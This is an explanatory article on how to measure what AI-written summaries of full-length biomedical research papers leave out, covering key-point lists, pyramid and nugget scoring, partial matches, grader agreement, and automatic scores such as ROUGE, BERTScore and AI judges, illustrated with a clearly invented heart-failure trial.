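# Measuring what AI summaries of full-length biomedical articles leave out

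## What a summary of a full biomedical article must do, and how it can fail

*A Survey for Biomedical Text Summarization* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines biomedical text summarisation roughly as shortening one or more medical or biological documents into a text that keeps the most important information. It divides the methods into extractive systems, which copy sentences out of a document and join them together, and abstractive systems, which write new ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally write new sentences. Their summaries of research papers are usually clean and confident, but that doesn't show whether they include what the reader needed from the paper, which is harder to check.

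### The parts of a research article

Reports of original medical research usually have an abstract followed by an introduction, methods, results and discussion. *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), specifies what belongs in each. The abstract gives the study's purpose, basic procedures, main findings and conclusions. The introduction explains the problem and states the question, and should contain no data from the study itself. The methods section should be detailed enough for someone else with the data to reproduce the results. The results appear in text, tables and figures. The committee tells authors not to repeat in the text everything in the tables, so some findings exist only in a table. The discussion compares the findings with earlier evidence and states the study's limitations.

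For randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, it is possible to see exactly how much of this an abstract should carry. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, give a 30-item checklist for the full report and a much shorter one for the abstract. Both include harms. Only the long list has secondary outcomes, changes to the plan after the trial began, the handling of missing data, how many participants dropped out and why, subgroup analyses, and limitations. (ICMJE does want important limitations in the abstract as well.)

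Laboratory papers show the same gap. Cohen, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text*, compared the abstracts and bodies of 97 articles on mouse genomics. Their program found 11 data values in brackets in all the abstracts together and 2,116 in the bodies, or about seven times as many per word in the bodies. Negations were also more frequent in the bodies. *Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization* reports that only 7% of the biomolecular events (one protein regulating another, for instance) that software extracted from article bodies also appeared in the same article's abstract. Many of the missing events are presumably background or minor detail, so the figure doesn't mean that abstracts omit 93% of what matters. But someone has to decide which events matter, and an article's authors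 have already made that choice in its abstract.

### How a language model receives the paper

To get a summary, a user uploads the article, often as a PDF, and types an instruction. Software turns the document into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. According to Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, the system for its models extracts the text of each page, at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page, and supplies it with an image of the page so that the model can use charts as well as sentences. The model then writes its summary token by token. Earlier models often forced engineers to cut papers short or feed them in pieces, as Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) note in *Less is More*. Length is hardly an obstacle now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a capacity of 1 million tokens for that model, released in September 2026. That is enough for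 about seventy articles from the journal eLife, which average 14,046 tokens by the count of Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) in *Abstracts or full text?* Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 can extract precise numbers from detailed scientific figures.

The model is often given no list of what the summary must contain. Evgin and colleagues tried ten instructions and chose "Summarize the following in layman's terms:", which specifies the audience but not what content to include.

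### Faithful, complete and readable

A summary can fail by making unsupported claims or by omitting key points. An *unsupported claim*, which computer scientists often call a hallucination, is a statement in the summary that the article does not back. *Faithfulness* means that the article supports every statement in the summary. A *key point* is a fact or finding from the article that experts judge a summary should contain, and an *omission* is a key point missing from the summary.

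Omission depends more on judgement than the other terms do. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a review mainly about patient records, treats an item as omitted if a medical professional would have included it, but professionals may disagree. *Do Peers See More in a Paper Than Its Authors?* (Divoli, Nakov and Hearst, 2012) compared the abstracts of papers on molecular interactions with the sentences in which other scientists later cited those papers. The citing sentences covered most of what the abstracts held and added more, so even the authors' own abstracts leave out things that their colleagues find worth repeating. A summary can also mention an event with too little emphasis. *FABLES* (2024), a study of AI summaries of whole books, gave annotators' comments about this their own category, separate from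 omissions and factual errors. A yes-or-no check of key points would miss this problem.

Researchers measure completeness in two ways. *Coverage* is the share of a paper's listed key points that appear in the summary, so a summary that includes six of eight has 75% coverage. It comes from *itemised grading*, in which the grader checks each key point separately. A *completeness rating* is a score based on the grader's impression of how fully the summary conveys the paper. It is usually a *holistic rating*, meaning the grader gives one overall score per quality, on a scale such as 1 to 5.

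*Fluency* is how grammatical, smooth and readable a text is, regardless of its content. Croxford and colleagues note that many evaluations assume fluency is adequate and grade the content. In *blinded grading*, the expert does not know who or what wrote the summary, which keeps opinions about AI out of the scores. The expert still sees the prose, though, and a good impression of the writing may raise the score for completeness (the halo effect).

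When graders score qualities separately, one summary can beat another on some and lose on others. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked blinded crowd workers to rate human reference summaries alongside summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources came from five collections and ranged from very long documents to sets of several texts. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for coherence. The raters were not biomedical experts and none of the collections was specifically biomedical, so the gaps may differ in size for research papers.

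### How a true summary can mislead

Here is an invented summary of an invented trial:

> In a randomised trial of 2,000 adults with heart failure, 8% of those taking the new drug needed a hospital stay within a year, against 12% of those taking placebo. The difference was statistically significant, and the investigators conclude that the drug reduces admissions.

Suppose the article supports every word of the summary, but its table of adverse events also shows acute kidney injury in 5% of patients on the drug and 1% on placebo. Suppose too that a subgroup analysis, planned in advance, found the entire benefit in patients under 75, who made up half of each group. The drug cut their admissions from 16% to 8%, while the rate among older patients was 8% in both groups. For every hundred people treated, then, the drug kept four out of hospital and gave four a kidney injury. A doctor who read only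 the summary would not guess that the trial gives little reason to prescribe the drug to an 80-year-old.

If experts had listed four key points (the design, the admissions result, the kidney injuries and the age restriction), coverage would be 50%. The summary is faithful in the narrow sense that it contains nothing unsupported, but it plainly fails in the wider sense that a faithful summary must not mislead as a whole.

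Both senses are in use. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, argued for the wide one using summaries made entirely of text copied from the source. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles and had people label the 1,600 summaries. About 30% had at least one problem. Some of these were false connections created by placing two sentences side by side, but in most of the problem cases the source still supported the summary, strictly speaking. The 30% includes 4.9% of all the summaries that had no broken reference or dangling "but" and still misled readers through what they selected. Two annotators thought that one summary would lead readers to believe that football players and wrestlers had won an eating contest. The same category of failure applies to biomedical summaries, but these rates come from older systems summarizing news, so they are a poor guide to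 how often a 2026 model misleads readers about a trial.

In medicine, "faithfulness" can have an even broader meaning. The criterion that Croxford and colleagues describe includes whether a text has preserved the content of its source, so a grader using it could mark the heart-failure summary down, even though the summary would get full marks in a sentence-by-sentence check. Two studies can therefore both report "faithfulness" and disagree about the same text without either having made an error. The narrow sense is more useful for measurement because it keeps unsupported claims separate from omissions. However, a high score in this sense is no evidence of completeness, since a one-line summary that correctly gave only the number of patients would also get full marks.

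### Why tests on abstracts say little about full papers

An abstract is already a summary. In the count by Evgin and colleagues, the average eLife abstract has 217 tokens, about a sixty-fifth of the article's length. In the PLOS journals, the average abstract has 349 tokens and the average article 8,902. A model that summarizes an abstract has little to choose between, and most of the text is important because the authors chose to include it. A model that summarizes the whole article has to find important details itself, such as the kidney injuries in a table. Doing well on abstracts is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarize full articles.

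A subtler problem affects tests that do supply the full text. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues point out that most scientific summarisation benchmarks score a summary by comparing it with the article's own abstract. Such a test cannot detect that a summary has left something out if the abstract leaves it out too.

Harms are the best-documented example of what abstracts leave out. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* (Bernal-Delgado and Fisher, 2008) examined 363 randomised trials that leading medical journals published in 2003. The main text reported harm in 243 of them, but the abstract mentioned it in only 130 of those (53.5%). For the other 113, an AI summary compared with the abstract would have matched it more closely by omitting the harm than by including it. Reporting has since improved. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of ten studies that found better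 abstracts after a guideline for them appeared, but they still warn that leaving important harms out of an abstract "could seriously mislead" interpretation of a trial.

Other mismatches between abstracts and full reports are common. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, found a median inconsistency of 39% across 17 studies, but 11 of those studies compared conference abstracts with papers published later, when the research itself may have changed. The rate can be lower within a single publication. One of the included surveys, of 400 psychology articles, found that 13% of abstracts contained something that contradicted the article or was absent from it.

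A "full text" file may not contain the whole article. The 1.88 million articles that Paraskevopoulou and colleagues prepared for training and testing have no tables or figures, only markers where the text refers to one. Westergaard, Stærfeldt and colleagues (2018), in *A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles*, converted PDFs to plain text and then deleted every line in which digits made up more than a tenth of the characters. This is a sensible way to remove unwanted text when looking for gene names, but it would also delete many rows of an adverse-events table. A model working from such a file cannot report the missing content, and a grader using the original PDF would count it as the model's omission.

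In a recent study, Evgin and colleagues gave two models either the abstract or the whole article, and the summaries made from abstracts scored better overall. But the models were tiny by current standards, at about a billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the summaries were for lay readers. The scores were automatic measures of readability, consistency with the source and similarity to an existing lay summary, and nobody checked the summaries against a list of key points. The experiment is good evidence that abstracts, which take less computation to process, are adequate input for small models that write for the public, but it leaves open whether a clinician who needs the adverse events can do without the full text.

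### What a grader has to read

A grader can judge a summary's fluency in a minute or two without opening the article or knowing much about its subject. Finding unsupported claims does require the article, but the grader only has to check each statement in the summary against it.

A grader can't find an omission by checking the summary's claims against the article. The two sentences about the heart-failure drug, for example, contain no hint that anyone's kidneys failed. To notice the gap, the grader has to start from the article, including its tables, decide what mattered in it, and then search the summary for each of those things. This takes a lot of an expert's time. Croxford and colleagues found that medical professionals' limited time restricts how large such evaluations can be, and that many grading schemes were built for one project with a single evaluator. A grader in a hurry may skim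 the article or rely on its abstract, and will still give the summary a score for completeness.

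## Listing a paper's key points and calculating how many a summary covers

To measure omissions, researchers first decide where an article's key points will come from, such as the abstract or a panel of experts. They split that content into single points and may give some more weight than others. A grader then looks for each point in the summary, and the coverage score is the share, or weighted share, of points found. The choices at each step can change a summary's score substantially, and can even reverse which of two summaries scores higher.

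Computer scientists developed most of these methods on news articles and web pages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long organised tests in which research groups enter systems for the same task. At its Document Understanding Conference (DUC), systems summarised sets of news articles. In some tests at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), systems answer broad questions from a large collection of documents. The calculations work just as well for a research paper, but the figures on cost and reliability may not apply.

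### Where the key points come from

The abstract is the easiest source of key points because it is already written. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), graders rated from 1 to 5 how well a summary of ten papers covered the key claim in each paper's abstract. In *The patient is more dead than alive*, Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022) compared AI-written conclusions with those in the abstracts of systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies.

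A list of key points made from an abstract misses whatever the authors left out of the abstract, notably harms. Some journals also ask authors for "highlights", a few bullet points on the main findings. These have the same weakness and are even shorter than abstracts.

Independent experts who read the whole article can list what its authors played down, but this is slow. NIST staff who wrote lists by hand for TREC in 2024 spent about two and a half hours on each question, according to Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*. When the staff instead edited a draft by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they needed about an hour. However, Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the draft may have anchored the editors, so that their lists resembled the model's more closely than lists written from scratch did. This is a serious risk for a study of omissions, because a model that tends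 to miss adverse events in tables may leave them out of both its draft list and its summary.

Assessors compiled TREC's older lists partly from competing systems' answers, so a fact that every system missed could easily stay off the list. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) objected in *The Pyramid Method* that a fact's appearance in a machine's answer is no evidence of its importance.

A coverage score can depend more on the choice of list than on the quality of the text. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) gives official results for 25 questions for which the organisers had two kinds of list. The median entry covered 49% of the essential points on lists written by people, but only 16% on lists generated by software. Differences in matching may explain part of the gap, but readers still need to know what was on the list to interpret a coverage figure.

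Instead of asking experts what matters in a clinical trial, a grader can check whether a summary gives the population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO), which doctors often use to describe trials. Otmakhova and colleagues checked for all but the comparator, which they dropped because it is usually a placebo or no treatment and only about 20% of the review abstracts in their sample named it. These elements are quick to list and comparable across trials, but they don't include what a trial found, so Otmakhova and colleagues also checked the direction of the effect and how certain the conclusion was. Even this longer list doesn't cover patients who dropped out, and it covers side effects only when they are the outcome under study. The misleading heart-failure summary in the previous section would pass on every item.

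Reporting checklists cover more kinds of information. The CONSORT checklist for abstracts includes harms, and researchers have used it to grade abstracts written by ChatGPT, but it lacks much of what the checklist for full reports requires. Checklists also list kinds of information rather than specific findings, so a summary that calls the side effects "mild" can be counted as reporting harms even if one patient in twenty had a kidney injury. Someone who has read the article still has to add the actual findings to the checklist, and laboratory papers need a different checklist.

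The most expensive method is probably also the safest for full papers. Several experts independently list the key points from the whole article, including its tables, and then compare their lists with a checklist in case they all missed the same point.

### Splitting the content into single points

A sentence in a paper often holds several findings, so the people making the list have to break it up. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), used units no longer than a clause and found them by comparing several human summaries of the same news stories. Four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing all included the accusation against two Libyans, and three also included 1991 as the date of the indictment. The accusation and the date became separate units because a writer can include the accusation without the date.

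The number of units grows with the number of people who write summaries. Four summaries of 100 words produced about 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten summaries produced about 60. Most of the added units appear in only one writer's summary. If every unit counts equally, adding writers therefore lowers the coverage score of every summary being tested.

A summary's coverage score also depends on how finely the key points are divided. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) gives an example from a question about African rulers' part in the slave trade. GPT-4o's draft list included, as a single essential point, that the rulers sold war captives, criminals and debtors. The human editors split this into three points and marked all three as inessential. An answer that mentioned only the war captives would partly match an essential point on the draft list, but on the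 edited list it would fully match one inessential point and miss two.

Another problem with small units is that they depend on each other. A reader can't use the date 1991 without knowing about the indictment, or "a reduction of four percentage points" without knowing that it was in hospital admissions. Nenkova and Passonneau noticed that the less common unit in such a pair usually depends on the more common one, but their score treats the two as separate. A research paper is full of findings that come with a number, a comparison group and a condition, so people listing its key points will face this problem more often than people splitting up a news story.

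### Weighting by agreement

In plain coverage, a drug's side effects and the name of its manufacturer count equally if both are on the list. The *pyramid method*, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced, weights each point by the number of people who chose it. Several people summarise the same source independently, and a point that appears in four of their summaries gets a weight of 4. The method is named after the usual shape of the result, with a few points that everyone included at the top and many that only one person included at the base. Nobody has to rate the importance of each point, because it is inferred from what people choose to write. The method also works if the experts write lists instead of summaries.

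One expert's summary is not enough to produce a reliable list of key points. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown collected ten human summaries for each of three sets of news articles and tested what happened when fewer of them went into the pyramid. With a single reference summary, one text's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on whose summary they used. A single reference also put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order, counting only pairs of texts that differed in content according to a pyramid of nine summaries. These reversals almost disappeared with four references, and Nenkova and colleagues recommend using four or five. They treat score differences of less than 0.06 as meaningless. These results come from 100-word summaries of news, and I expect specialists reading a long paper to differ at least as much. Many evaluations of biomedical summaries nevertheless use only one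 reference, the paper's abstract.

TREC has used a simpler system since 2003. Its assessors label each fact, or *nugget*, "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is worth having but not essential. For a question about AARP, the American organisation for older people, they labelled the minimum age of 50 vital and volunteers doing most of its work okay.

*Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) showed that this scoring can fail badly when the vital list is short. In the early tests, okay nuggets did not count towards recall, the measure that corresponds to coverage. The list for the F-16 fighter had only one vital nugget, that the first F-16s were built in 1974, so an answer that covered everything else about the aircraft scored zero. In 2005, the median score was zero on 44 of the 75 questions. The problem had not fully disappeared by 2026,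 when two of the 25 hand-written lists had no vital nuggets, so even a perfect system could score no more than 0.92.

As a compromise, Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed that one assessor write the list and several others label each nugget vital or okay, with the number of "vital" votes becoming its weight. This takes much less work than having everyone write a list. They found that a second assessor made the ranking of systems clearly more representative of the group's opinions, while further assessors added little in that respect. This is consistent with the advice to use four or five people, because Lin and Demner-Fushman were ranking systems over 50 to 75 questions, where many individual quirks cancel out, and their assessors all worked from the same list. A researcher scoring one summary of one paper can't rely on that averaging.

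The votes on which facts are vital vary widely. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, print nine sets of labels for six facts about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. The fact most often labelled vital, that the couple married in St George's Chapel at Windsor, got six of the nine votes. One assessor labelled the facts twice and changed their mind about whether the couple's long courtship was vital. The assessors were told to work fast, and a royal wedding leaves more room for taste than a drug trial does, but experts judging a trial may also disagree because they have different interests.

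Dang and Lin therefore question whether a pooled weight represents anyone's opinion. Suppose a kidney specialist and two cardiologists list the key points of a trial, and only the kidney specialist includes a rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney damage. That point gets the lowest weight, although it may matter most for some patients. Dang and Lin instead score the summary separately against each person's list and average the results. In their data, this gave almost the same overall results as pooling, but the separate scores would also show that a summary served the cardiologists well and the kidney specialist badly.

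In both approaches, a point's weight reflects how many people noticed it, not how much damage leaving it out would do. If all three experts skim the results and miss a table of adverse events, those events get no weight, however harmful it would be to omit them.

### A worked example

Suppose three experts read the full report of the invented heart-failure trial and each list its key points. Together they produce ten points, including a few details missing from the earlier account. A grader then checks two summaries, A and B.

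| Key point | Weight (experts who listed it) | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, placebo-controlled trial in 2,000 adults with heart failure | 3 | yes | no |
| Hospital admission within a year: 8% on the drug, 12% on placebo | 3 | yes | yes |
| Acute kidney injury: 5% on the drug, 1% on placebo | 3 | yes | no |
| The entire benefit was in patients under 75 | 3 | yes | no |
| Similar death rates in both groups | 2 | yes | yes |
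| A fifth of patients stopped taking the drug | 2 | no | yes |
| No follow-up beyond one year | 2 | no | no |
| Slight fall in blood pressure | 1 | yes | yes |
| Half the usual dose for patients with weak kidneys | 1 | no | yes |
| The manufacturer paid for the trial | 1 | no | yes |

Each summary contains six of the ten points, so plain coverage is 0.60 for both. The equal scores are hard to accept because B includes who paid for the trial but omits that the drug injured kidneys.

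Weighted coverage is the total weight of the points in the summary divided by the total weight of all the points on the list, which here is 21. The six points in A weigh 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, and the six in B weigh 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. The scores are 15/21 = 0.71 for A and 10/21 = 0.48 for B.

The original pyramid score instead divides the total weight of the points a summary covers by the highest total possible with the same number of points. For six points, that maximum is 16, from four points of weight 3 and two of weight 2, so A scores 15/16 = 0.94 and B scores 10/16 = 0.63. This assumes that neither summary contains points that are not on the list. Unlisted points have no weight but add to the summary's size. If B also had two of them, its weight would be divided by that of the best eight points, which is 19, and its score would fall to 10/19 = 0.53.

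This makes the original pyramid score a poor measure of completeness, though a good one of selection. A one-line summary that gave only the admissions result would score a perfect 3/3, but its weighted coverage would be 3/21, or 0.14.

Nenkova and colleagues also describe a modified score, which sets the size of the ideal summary to the average number of points in the experts' own summaries. Here the three experts made 21 choices, an average of seven each. The seven highest-weighted points have a total weight of 18, so A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.56. At DUC in 2005, the modified score distinguished between systems better than the original and was less sensitive to graders' mistakes. It also saves work because graders don't have to count the unlisted points.

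| Score | A | B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coverage | 0.60 | 0.60 | How many of the listed points the summary contains |
| Weighted coverage | 0.71 | 0.48 | How much of the listed content it contains, with widely shared choices counting for more |
| Original pyramid score | 0.94 | 0.63 | How well the writer chose, given the number of points in the summary |
| Modified pyramid score | 0.83 | 0.56 | How close it comes to an ideal summary of the experts' usual size |
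| Vital points only | 1.00 | 0.25 | Whether the essentials are there |

The last row counts only the four points that all three experts listed, treating them as vital. A then gets a perfect score, even though it omits that a fifth of the patients stopped taking the drug. TREC has also tried giving an okay nugget half the weight of a vital one, which here would produce scores of 0.71 for A and 0.50 for B.

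Weighted coverage is the most natural main score for a study of omissions, and the list of missing points should accompany it. All the summaries need the same length limit, since a longer text can hold more points.

### When a summary gives half of a point

So far each key point has counted as either present or absent, but summaries often give a result without its number or without the condition that limits it. The grader has to decide whether a passage means the same as the key point, even in different words, and how to score it if it covers only part of the point.

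DUC's graders used to estimate how much of each unit's meaning a summary expressed, in steps of 20%. This scale was too fine to apply consistently. Nenkova and Passonneau cite an earlier finding that people who repeated such judgements agreed with themselves only 82% of the time. Later schemes mostly have three levels. *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) gives 100 for full coverage of a point, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for none, and averages the scores. In one example, a key point is that a student uses a meditation app called Calm for 15 minutes each morning. The summary mentions Calm but not the daily 15 minutes, so it gets 50 for that point. It fully covers one of the other two points and omits the other, so its overall coverage is (100 + 50 + 0)/3 = 50.

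TREC now prefers a strict rule that gives no credit for partial matches. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main score counts only vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

The rule for scoring partial matches can determine which summary scores higher. Suppose summary A reports that the drug reduced admissions but omits the two percentages, and says the benefit "may vary with age" when the trial found it only in patients under 75. A then partially matches two key points, each with a weight of 3. Suppose also that all of summary B's matches are complete.

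| Rule for partial matches | A, weighted coverage | B, weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 15/21 = 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Half credit | 12/21 = 0.57 | 0.48 |
| No credit | 9/21 = 0.43 | 0.48 |

Under the strict rule B comes out ahead, even though A is the only one of the two to warn of kidney injuries.

The choice of rule matters more when graders call more matches partial, so it matters little with human graders and a good deal when a model does the matching. In the TREC data of Pradeep and colleagues, people labelled 3.5% to 6.6% of their judgements partial, whereas GPT-4o labelled about 18% partial on the same lists. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results* shows the effect on one entry, built on GPT-4o mini. With human grading, it scored 0.53 on vital nuggets under the strict rule and 0.55 with half credit, a difference of 0.02. When GPT-4o wrote the lists and did the matching, the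 same entry scored 0.43 and 0.55, a difference of 0.12.

There is an argument for strict matching in medicine. Otmakhova and colleagues point out that a doctor will probably spot a completely irrelevant conclusion but may miss a small error and apply the finding to the wrong patients. They therefore count a match as wrong if the summary names something broader or narrower than the reference does, such as painkillers in general when the review was about acetaminophen (paracetamol). They tested two language models of the time, BART and LED, which wrote a conclusion from the background section of a systematic review and the abstracts of up to 25 of the studies it cited. Of BART's conclusions, 45% had the right population, intervention and outcome, and only 9% also had the right direction of effect and degree of certainty.

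But that rule combines two kinds of failure in one score. If a summary says that a drug works in "adults" when the trial found a benefit only in those under 75, the summary has omitted a qualifier and arguably made an unsupported claim. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes another combined score, in which a sentence that mentions a nugget earns credit only if the documents it cites support it. This is reasonable for judging whether a report is trustworthy overall, but less useful for studying omissions, because a report can score low without leaving anything out.

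List-makers can avoid some of the trouble by making the number or the qualifier a separate point. A grader then marks yes or no for each of "the drug reduced admissions", "from 12% to 8%" and "only in patients under 75". One finding now counts three times unless the weights correct for this. For trials, separate points still seem better than leaving each grader to decide how much to deduct for a missing percentage, provided the list-makers set the weights before they see any summaries.

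### How well graders agree

Laban and colleagues report the most encouraging figures on matching. Two of the researchers and two professional annotators independently graded the same 35 summaries, which required 240 judgements about whether a summary covered a point fully, partly or not at all. The average correlation between pairs of graders was 0.77, where 1 would mean their scores rose and fell exactly together. When graders agreed that a summary covered a point, they also agreed on which bullet point covered it in 95% of cases. Each summary took about four minutes to grade.

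However, the material was unusually easy to grade. Language models had written the source documents, which were conversations and news articles, and the researchers had chosen beforehand which facts each document would contain, so there was no dispute about what belonged on the list. Each fact was meant to be specific, independent of the others and present in at least five documents. The summaries were bullet points, and the instructions told the models how many to write.

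Experts have to identify a research paper's key points before anyone can match them to a summary, and they may disagree about which points belong on the list. The findings depend on one another, and a free-form summary may spread one finding over three sentences or hint at it in a subordinate clause. Deciding whether "renal function worsened" matches "acute kidney injury in 5%" takes medical knowledge. The figure of 0.77 is therefore best read as what careful graders can achieve when the list is fixed and the points are clear. The four minutes also exclude the time spent making the list, which took hours for a TREC question. Two graders' marks can also correlate perfectly even if one grader is consistently stricter.

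Agreement was lower for human-written sources. At DUC in 2005, pairs of untrained volunteers working under time pressure matched 250-word summaries of news articles against pyramids of 88 to 171 units. Nenkova and colleagues measured the volunteers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 across six sets of articles. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.67. Agreement on making the list can be higher. Nenkova and Passonneau reached 0.81 when they each divided the same four summaries into units, but they had invented the method.

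The one biomedical test here falls in between. Otmakhova and colleagues asked five outside annotators, one of them a medical professional, to grade 40 of the AI-written conclusions with yes-or-no questions. On population, intervention and outcome, they agreed with the main annotator 87% of the time. Agreement among all six graders, corrected for chance, was 0.66. Some annotators had trouble telling "there is no evidence of an effect" from "there is evidence of no effect", an important distinction for doctors. These conclusions were short, so the result is little evidence of how well annotators would agree when matching a long list of findings to a page of prose.

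Graders agree more closely on total scores than on individual units. The DUC volunteers often disagreed about which units a summary contained, but their modified pyramid scores still correlated at between 0.78 and 0.95, because one grader's extra matches in one place made up for missed matches in another. Coverage can therefore rank systems fairly well even with imperfect graders. This averaging does not make individual judgements more reliable, so if a grader reports that a summary left out a particular harm, a second grader should check the text.

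## How well automatic scores and AI judges detect missing content

Grading by hand is too slow for a study that compares dozens of models on hundreds of papers, so most such studies score summaries with software. The simplest programs compare a summary's words with those of a reference summary. Others compare meanings, try to answer questions from the summary, or have a second language model, the AI judge, grade it. Tests against experts suggest that these scores are much more reliable for ranking good systems above bad ones than for showing that a particular finding is missing, although researchers often treat them as measures of completeness.

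### Counting shared words

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which dates from 2004, takes in a summary and a reference, usually a human summary of the same text. The article itself plays no part in the calculation. In the recall version,

ROUGE-N recall = (N-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary) ÷ (all N-word sequences in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The formula resembles coverage, but it uses words instead of key points and weights every word equally.

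That is a problem when one short word carries the finding, as in this pair about the invented heart-failure trial:

> Reference: The drug did not reduce hospital admissions in patients over 75.
>
> Summary: The drug did reduce hospital admissions in patients over 75.

Ten of the reference's eleven words are in the summary, so ROUGE-1 recall is 10/11 = 0.91. ROUGE-2 recall is 8/10 = 0.80. Both scores are high even though the summary reverses the result. An accurate paraphrase, "Above the age of 75, people on the medicine were hospitalised just as often", shares only "the" and "75" with the reference, so its recall is 2/11 = 0.18 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2.

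In longer texts, omitting a few important words barely lowers the score. With a 200-word reference, losing "not" lowers ROUGE-1 recall by at most 0.005, and losing the qualifier "in patients under 75" lowers it by at most 0.02. A few harmless changes of wording elsewhere would lower it as much.

ROUGE also doesn't penalize a summary for omitting content that the reference omits, such as harms left out of an abstract. Many studies combine recall with precision, the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference, so including those harms can lower a summary's score.

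### Comparing meanings and asking questions

BERTScore can match paraphrases, such as "medicine" and "drug". It uses a language model to turn each token of both texts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. For each token in the reference, it finds the most similar token in the summary, then averages these similarities to get the recall score. But BERTScore still needs a reference, and a missing "not" or age limit accounts for only a few of the many tokens in the average.

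Question-based scores such as QuestEval use a program to generate questions from one text and try to answer them from another. To test completeness, the program would generate a question from the article, such as how many patients on the drug had a kidney injury, and look for the answer in the summary. If the summary doesn't contain the answer, that information is missing. This comes closer to checking key points, but it can detect a missing key point only if the program generates a question about it.

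The evidence on biomedical text is discouraging, but it comes from checking summaries' statements against the source, not from looking for missing content. In *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, Fang, Dai and Karimi (2024) had seven models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, write 175 plain-language summaries from each article's title, authors, abstract and first section. Two doctors labelled the summaries' 1,445 sentences as faithful or not. Cohen's kappa between QuestEval and the doctors was 0.01, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. QuestEval labelled 97% of the sentences unfaithful, while the doctors labelled 11% unfaithful. A similar program, QAFactEval, reached a kappa of 0.11.

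Fang and colleagues suggest that question-based scoring programs ask mostly about people and places, which suits news articles, and overlook diseases and species. The best AI judge in the test, Claude 3, scored 0.35 and caught 38% of the unfaithful sentences. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they show why researchers turned from question-based scores to AI judges.

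### Two kinds of AI judge

An AI judge can read the article itself, so it doesn't need a reference summary. In the simplest setup, researchers give it the article and the summary and ask it to rate each quality from 1 to 5, as an expert would in a holistic rating.

The alternative is to check the summary against a list of key facts. In the system *FineSurE* (2024) describes, a language model matches each fact to the summary sentences that express it, if any. People can write the list, or a model can extract it. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) explains that the completeness score is coverage, the share of listed facts that the summary expresses. Faithfulness needs a separate check because a false sentence doesn't reduce the number of matched facts.

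The itemised score followed human judgements of completeness much more closely than G-Eval did, a well-known AI judge that gives holistic scores. On individual facts, the system's matching reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65. This is near the top of the range for the human volunteers who matched news summaries at DUC, but just below 0.667, the minimum researchers usually accept even for tentative conclusions. The software's result for any single fact therefore needs checking, even if the list of facts is good.

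### How closely the scores follow experts

The TREC plain-language track tested word-overlap scores under more favourable conditions than most tests do, because it had four human rewrites of every abstract to serve as references. In 2023, the organisers asked teams to rewrite 400 biomedical abstracts for the public, sentence by sentence (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*). Science-writing experts graded a sample of the output for simplicity, completeness and faithfulness.

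Scores based on word overlap still agreed poorly with the experts' ratings. Two entries had ROUGE-1 scores of 53 and 72, yet the experts rated their completeness at 95.7 and 95.3 out of 100. BERTScore did much better, but this is weak evidence that it would detect an omission from a full paper, because rewriting an abstract sentence by sentence requires little choice about what to include. The organisers stopped using reference texts in 2024 and spent the money on more human grading.

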